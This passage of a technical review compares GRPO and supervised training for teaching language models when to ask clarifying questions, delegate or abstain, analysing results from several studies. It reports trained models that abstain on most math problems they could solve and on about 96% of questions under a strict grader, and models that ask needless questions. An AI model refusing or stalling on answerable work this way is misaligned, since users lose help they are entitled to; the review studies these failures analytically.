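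Supervised training did well here partly because it had many labels. Its accuracy on a sample that needed several questions rose from 33% with 150 labeled conversations to 71% with 11,035 real ones, and adding synthetic conversations raised it to 88%. Reinforcement learning helped more when there were fewer labels. The model trained only on real conversations earned an average reward of 0.908 by itself and 0.945 with a BACE chooser, which is higher than any result in the table. Supervised training also doesn't use the penalty for asking, so a developer who wanted fewer questions would need new labels instead of just a new penalty, as with reinforcement learning.

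### When training changes the ability to answer

Imitation has a different weakness when a model has to judge its own ability, because training can damage the ability being judged. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. To create labels, they had each model attempt every problem five times before training. They labeled a mathematics problem "solve" if at least one attempt succeeded, and a multiple-choice science question "solve" if at least three did.

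GRPO and three kinds of supervised training used the same labels. GRPO gave a reward of 1 for the labeled decision and −1 for the other. In one kind of supervised training, the model learned to output only the label. In the other two, it learned to give an explanation before the label, using example explanations from either the untrained model or a stronger one.

The two labeling rules set different thresholds for delegating. A model with a chance p of solving a mathematics problem in one attempt succeeds at least once in five attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵, which is above one half when p is above 13%. The reward therefore encourages the model to attempt some mathematics problems it will probably get wrong. The threshold for science questions is 50%.

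GRPO produced the best decisions on mathematics for all six models. On science, it was best for three, tied for two and behind for one. The methods differed more clearly in how much of their original problem-solving performance the models kept. Models trained with GRPO kept all of it on average, while those trained on labels alone kept 33.7% on mathematics and 19.9% on science. Models trained with explanations kept between 82.6% and 90.5%.

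Yang and colleagues also tried to make supervised training less damaging, for instance by mixing in ordinary problems or penalizing drift from the original model. On mathematics, the best of these variants scored 0.73 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.75 for a 4-billion-parameter one, on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights both decisions equally. GRPO scored 0.84 and 0.85. These GRPO scores are 0.04 and 0.05 higher than the 0.80 that both models scored in the main comparison, so gaps of 0.01 or 0.02, such as those for the two largest Qwen models on mathematics, mean little.

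GRPO needed an extra step at the start here too. Yang and colleagues first trained on problems that the untrained model sometimes chose to solve and sometimes to delegate, to avoid groups of responses that gave no training signal. Supervised training on the same problems still scored only 0.69 and 0.71.

### Using GRPO after supervised training

*CLAIM* combines imitation with GRPO. It labels queries without human annotators by having five language models answer each one. If the answers differ widely in meaning, the query probably needs a clarification question. Another model judges whether the query is complete, and a further one settles disagreements, which arose for 52% of the training examples. An 8-billion-parameter model first learns to imitate about 10,000 of these examples. It is then trained with GRPO, mainly on the most uncertain queries, and rewarded for outputs that match the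 labeled decision, make sense and follow the required format. This version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

The table shows the effect of each part of the method on three tests. The first figure in each cell is the share of queries for which the model correctly decided whether to ask. The second is the share of the model's questions that were about the right missing detail.

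| Training | ClariLM-test | IN3 | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, labels only from differing answers | 74.6%, 53.9% | 79.6%, 64.2% | 48.6%, 47.0% |
| Supervised, labels only from the judge of completeness | 73.4%, 53.3% | 76.9%, 61.1% | 51.4%, 50.6% |
| Supervised, without choosing questions by information gain | 77.7%, 43.1% | 80.6%, 50.5% | 60.4%, 45.0% |
| Supervised, full data | 79.6%, 55.2% | 85.2%, 71.6% | 62.0%, 62.3% |
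| Supervised, then GRPO | 81.9%, 56.8% | 87.0%, 63.2% | 65.2%, 63.7% |

Better labels helped more than GRPO. Combining the two sources of labels improved decisions on CLAMBER by more than 10 percentage points, while GRPO improved them by about 3. Half of the CLAMBER queries need a clarifying question, so the models trained on only one source of labels did about as well as random guessing.

GRPO improved results on CLAMBER, but the model also asked more needless questions. The published scores imply that it went from asking on about 63% of ambiguous queries to 74%, and from 39% of clear queries to 44%. On ClariLM-test, it asked on more of the ambiguous queries but not on more of the clear ones.

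On IN3, GRPO corrected only two of 108 decisions, and eight fewer questions were about the right detail. The paper doesn't discuss this decline. Since 95 of the 108 queries need a question, a model that always asked would be right 88.0% of the time, slightly more often than the trained model.

The experiment doesn't include a model trained only with GRPO, so it can't show how much the supervised stage contributes to the final result. It also doesn't compare uncertain queries with a random selection, or GRPO with a longer supervised stage. Any additional training might have produced some of the gain.

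### Three reward levels for answering and abstaining

Wei and colleagues also compared GRPO with supervised training on factual questions. Their binary reward almost eliminated abstentions. Their main method, TruthRL, instead gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. By the threshold formula, the model should abstain when its chance of being right is below 50%.

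An abstention isn't a help request, so these experiments can show whether a reward teaches a model to recognize likely mistakes, but not whether the model would ask a useful question or use the reply well.

The table gives averages over four tests for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that received retrieved documents with each question.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
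| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Supervised, answers only | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| Supervised, with some "I don't know" labels | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, two reward levels | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| GRPO, three reward levels | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Three reward levels reduced correct answers by 7.8 percentage points and wrong answers by 28.9 points compared with two levels. On balance, only about one in five of the answers the model gave up would have been right, so abstaining was the better choice under this reward.

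The supervised baseline used a much lower threshold for "I don't know" labels. Wei and colleagues gave a question that label only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. If the model answers a question correctly just 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 256 answers is right and the question keeps its ordinary label. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the training method with the effect of the threshold. A fairer baseline would use the "I don't know" label whenever fewer than half of the sampled answers are right.

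The threshold is harder to credit for the results of a test on school mathematics. The untrained model solved 83.0% of the problems. After supervised training with "I don't know" labels on factual questions, it solved only 2.4% of the math problems and abstained on 91.3%. The model trained with GRPO and three reward levels solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%. Supervised training had apparently taught the model to say "I don't know" regardless of whether it could solve the problem.

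Wei and colleagues also changed the reward for abstaining, which checks the threshold rule directly. These results are for CRAG, one of the four tests.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model abstained more as the reward for abstaining rose, as the rule predicts. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 removed 6.1 points of correct answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones, so about 63% of the lost answers were right, which is between the thresholds for those two rewards. But only 13% of the answers lost when the reward rose from −0.5 to 0 were right, below the expected range of 25% to 50%.

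Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining because it gives the highest score when they subtract wrong answers from correct ones. But that score also counts each abstention as 0. If each abstention counted for half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score 51.6 and the one trained with 0 would score 49.2. The best reward therefore depends on how much an abstention is worth to the developer.

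The reward also depends on what grades the answers. When fixed rules replaced the language model that normally graded them, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and answered none correctly. Strict rules can reject a correct answer because of its wording. If they accept only 40% of correct answers, even a model that is always right earns an average of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 by answering, so it does better by abstaining. A grader this strict would also push a model toward asking for help.

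GRPO also did better than direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on prepared pairs of better and worse outputs. The model was wrong on 51.1% of questions after DPO and 18.8% after GRPO. Repeating DPO with new pairs from the updated model reduced its error rate to 31.7% after three rounds, but a fourth round raised it to 42.8%. GRPO samples new outputs throughout training, so its comparisons reflect what the model currently knows.

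### What each approach needs

The table includes the main alternatives from earlier experiments. "Answers" means the correct final answers or task results.

| Approach | Labels | Simulated user | Confidence estimate | Limit on over-asking | Observed failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward per request (De Min and colleagues) | Answers | No | No | Asking earns less than a correct answer | With equal rewards, one model asked 15.1 times per question |
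| GRPO with a penalty per question (Khebour and Krishnaswamy) | Answers, and oracle choices for the starting model | Yes | No | 0.1 per question | One run in five stopped asking second questions |
| BACE, a separate chooser (Khebour and Krishnaswamy) | Same as above | Yes | No, but tracks remaining items | 0.1 per question | Some short runs often failed to ask |
| Bonus for needed requests (Wang and colleagues) | Answers, and which tasks lack a fact | Yes | No | Penalty on complete tasks | With misleading details, asked on 94.8% of problems but solved 49.4% |
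| Information gain (*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*) | Answers, and which queries are ambiguous | Yes | Only in training | Penalty on clear queries | One model asked on 26.0% of clear queries |
| Supervised training on labels alone (Yang and colleagues) | Whether to solve or delegate | No | No | "Solve" labels | Models lost most of their ability to solve problems |
| Supervised training, then GRPO (*CLAIM*) | Decisions and questions written by models | Only to make the data | Only to make the data | Labels for clear queries | Asked on about 44% of clear CLAMBER queries |
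| Three reward levels (Wei and colleagues) | Answers | No | No | Abstaining earns less than a correct answer | With a strict grader, abstained on about 96% of questions |
| Confidence rule, in code or trained with CAPT (You and colleagues) | Answers, to calibrate confidence | No | Yes | Expected score of asking | CAPT models sometimes treated equivalent offers differently |
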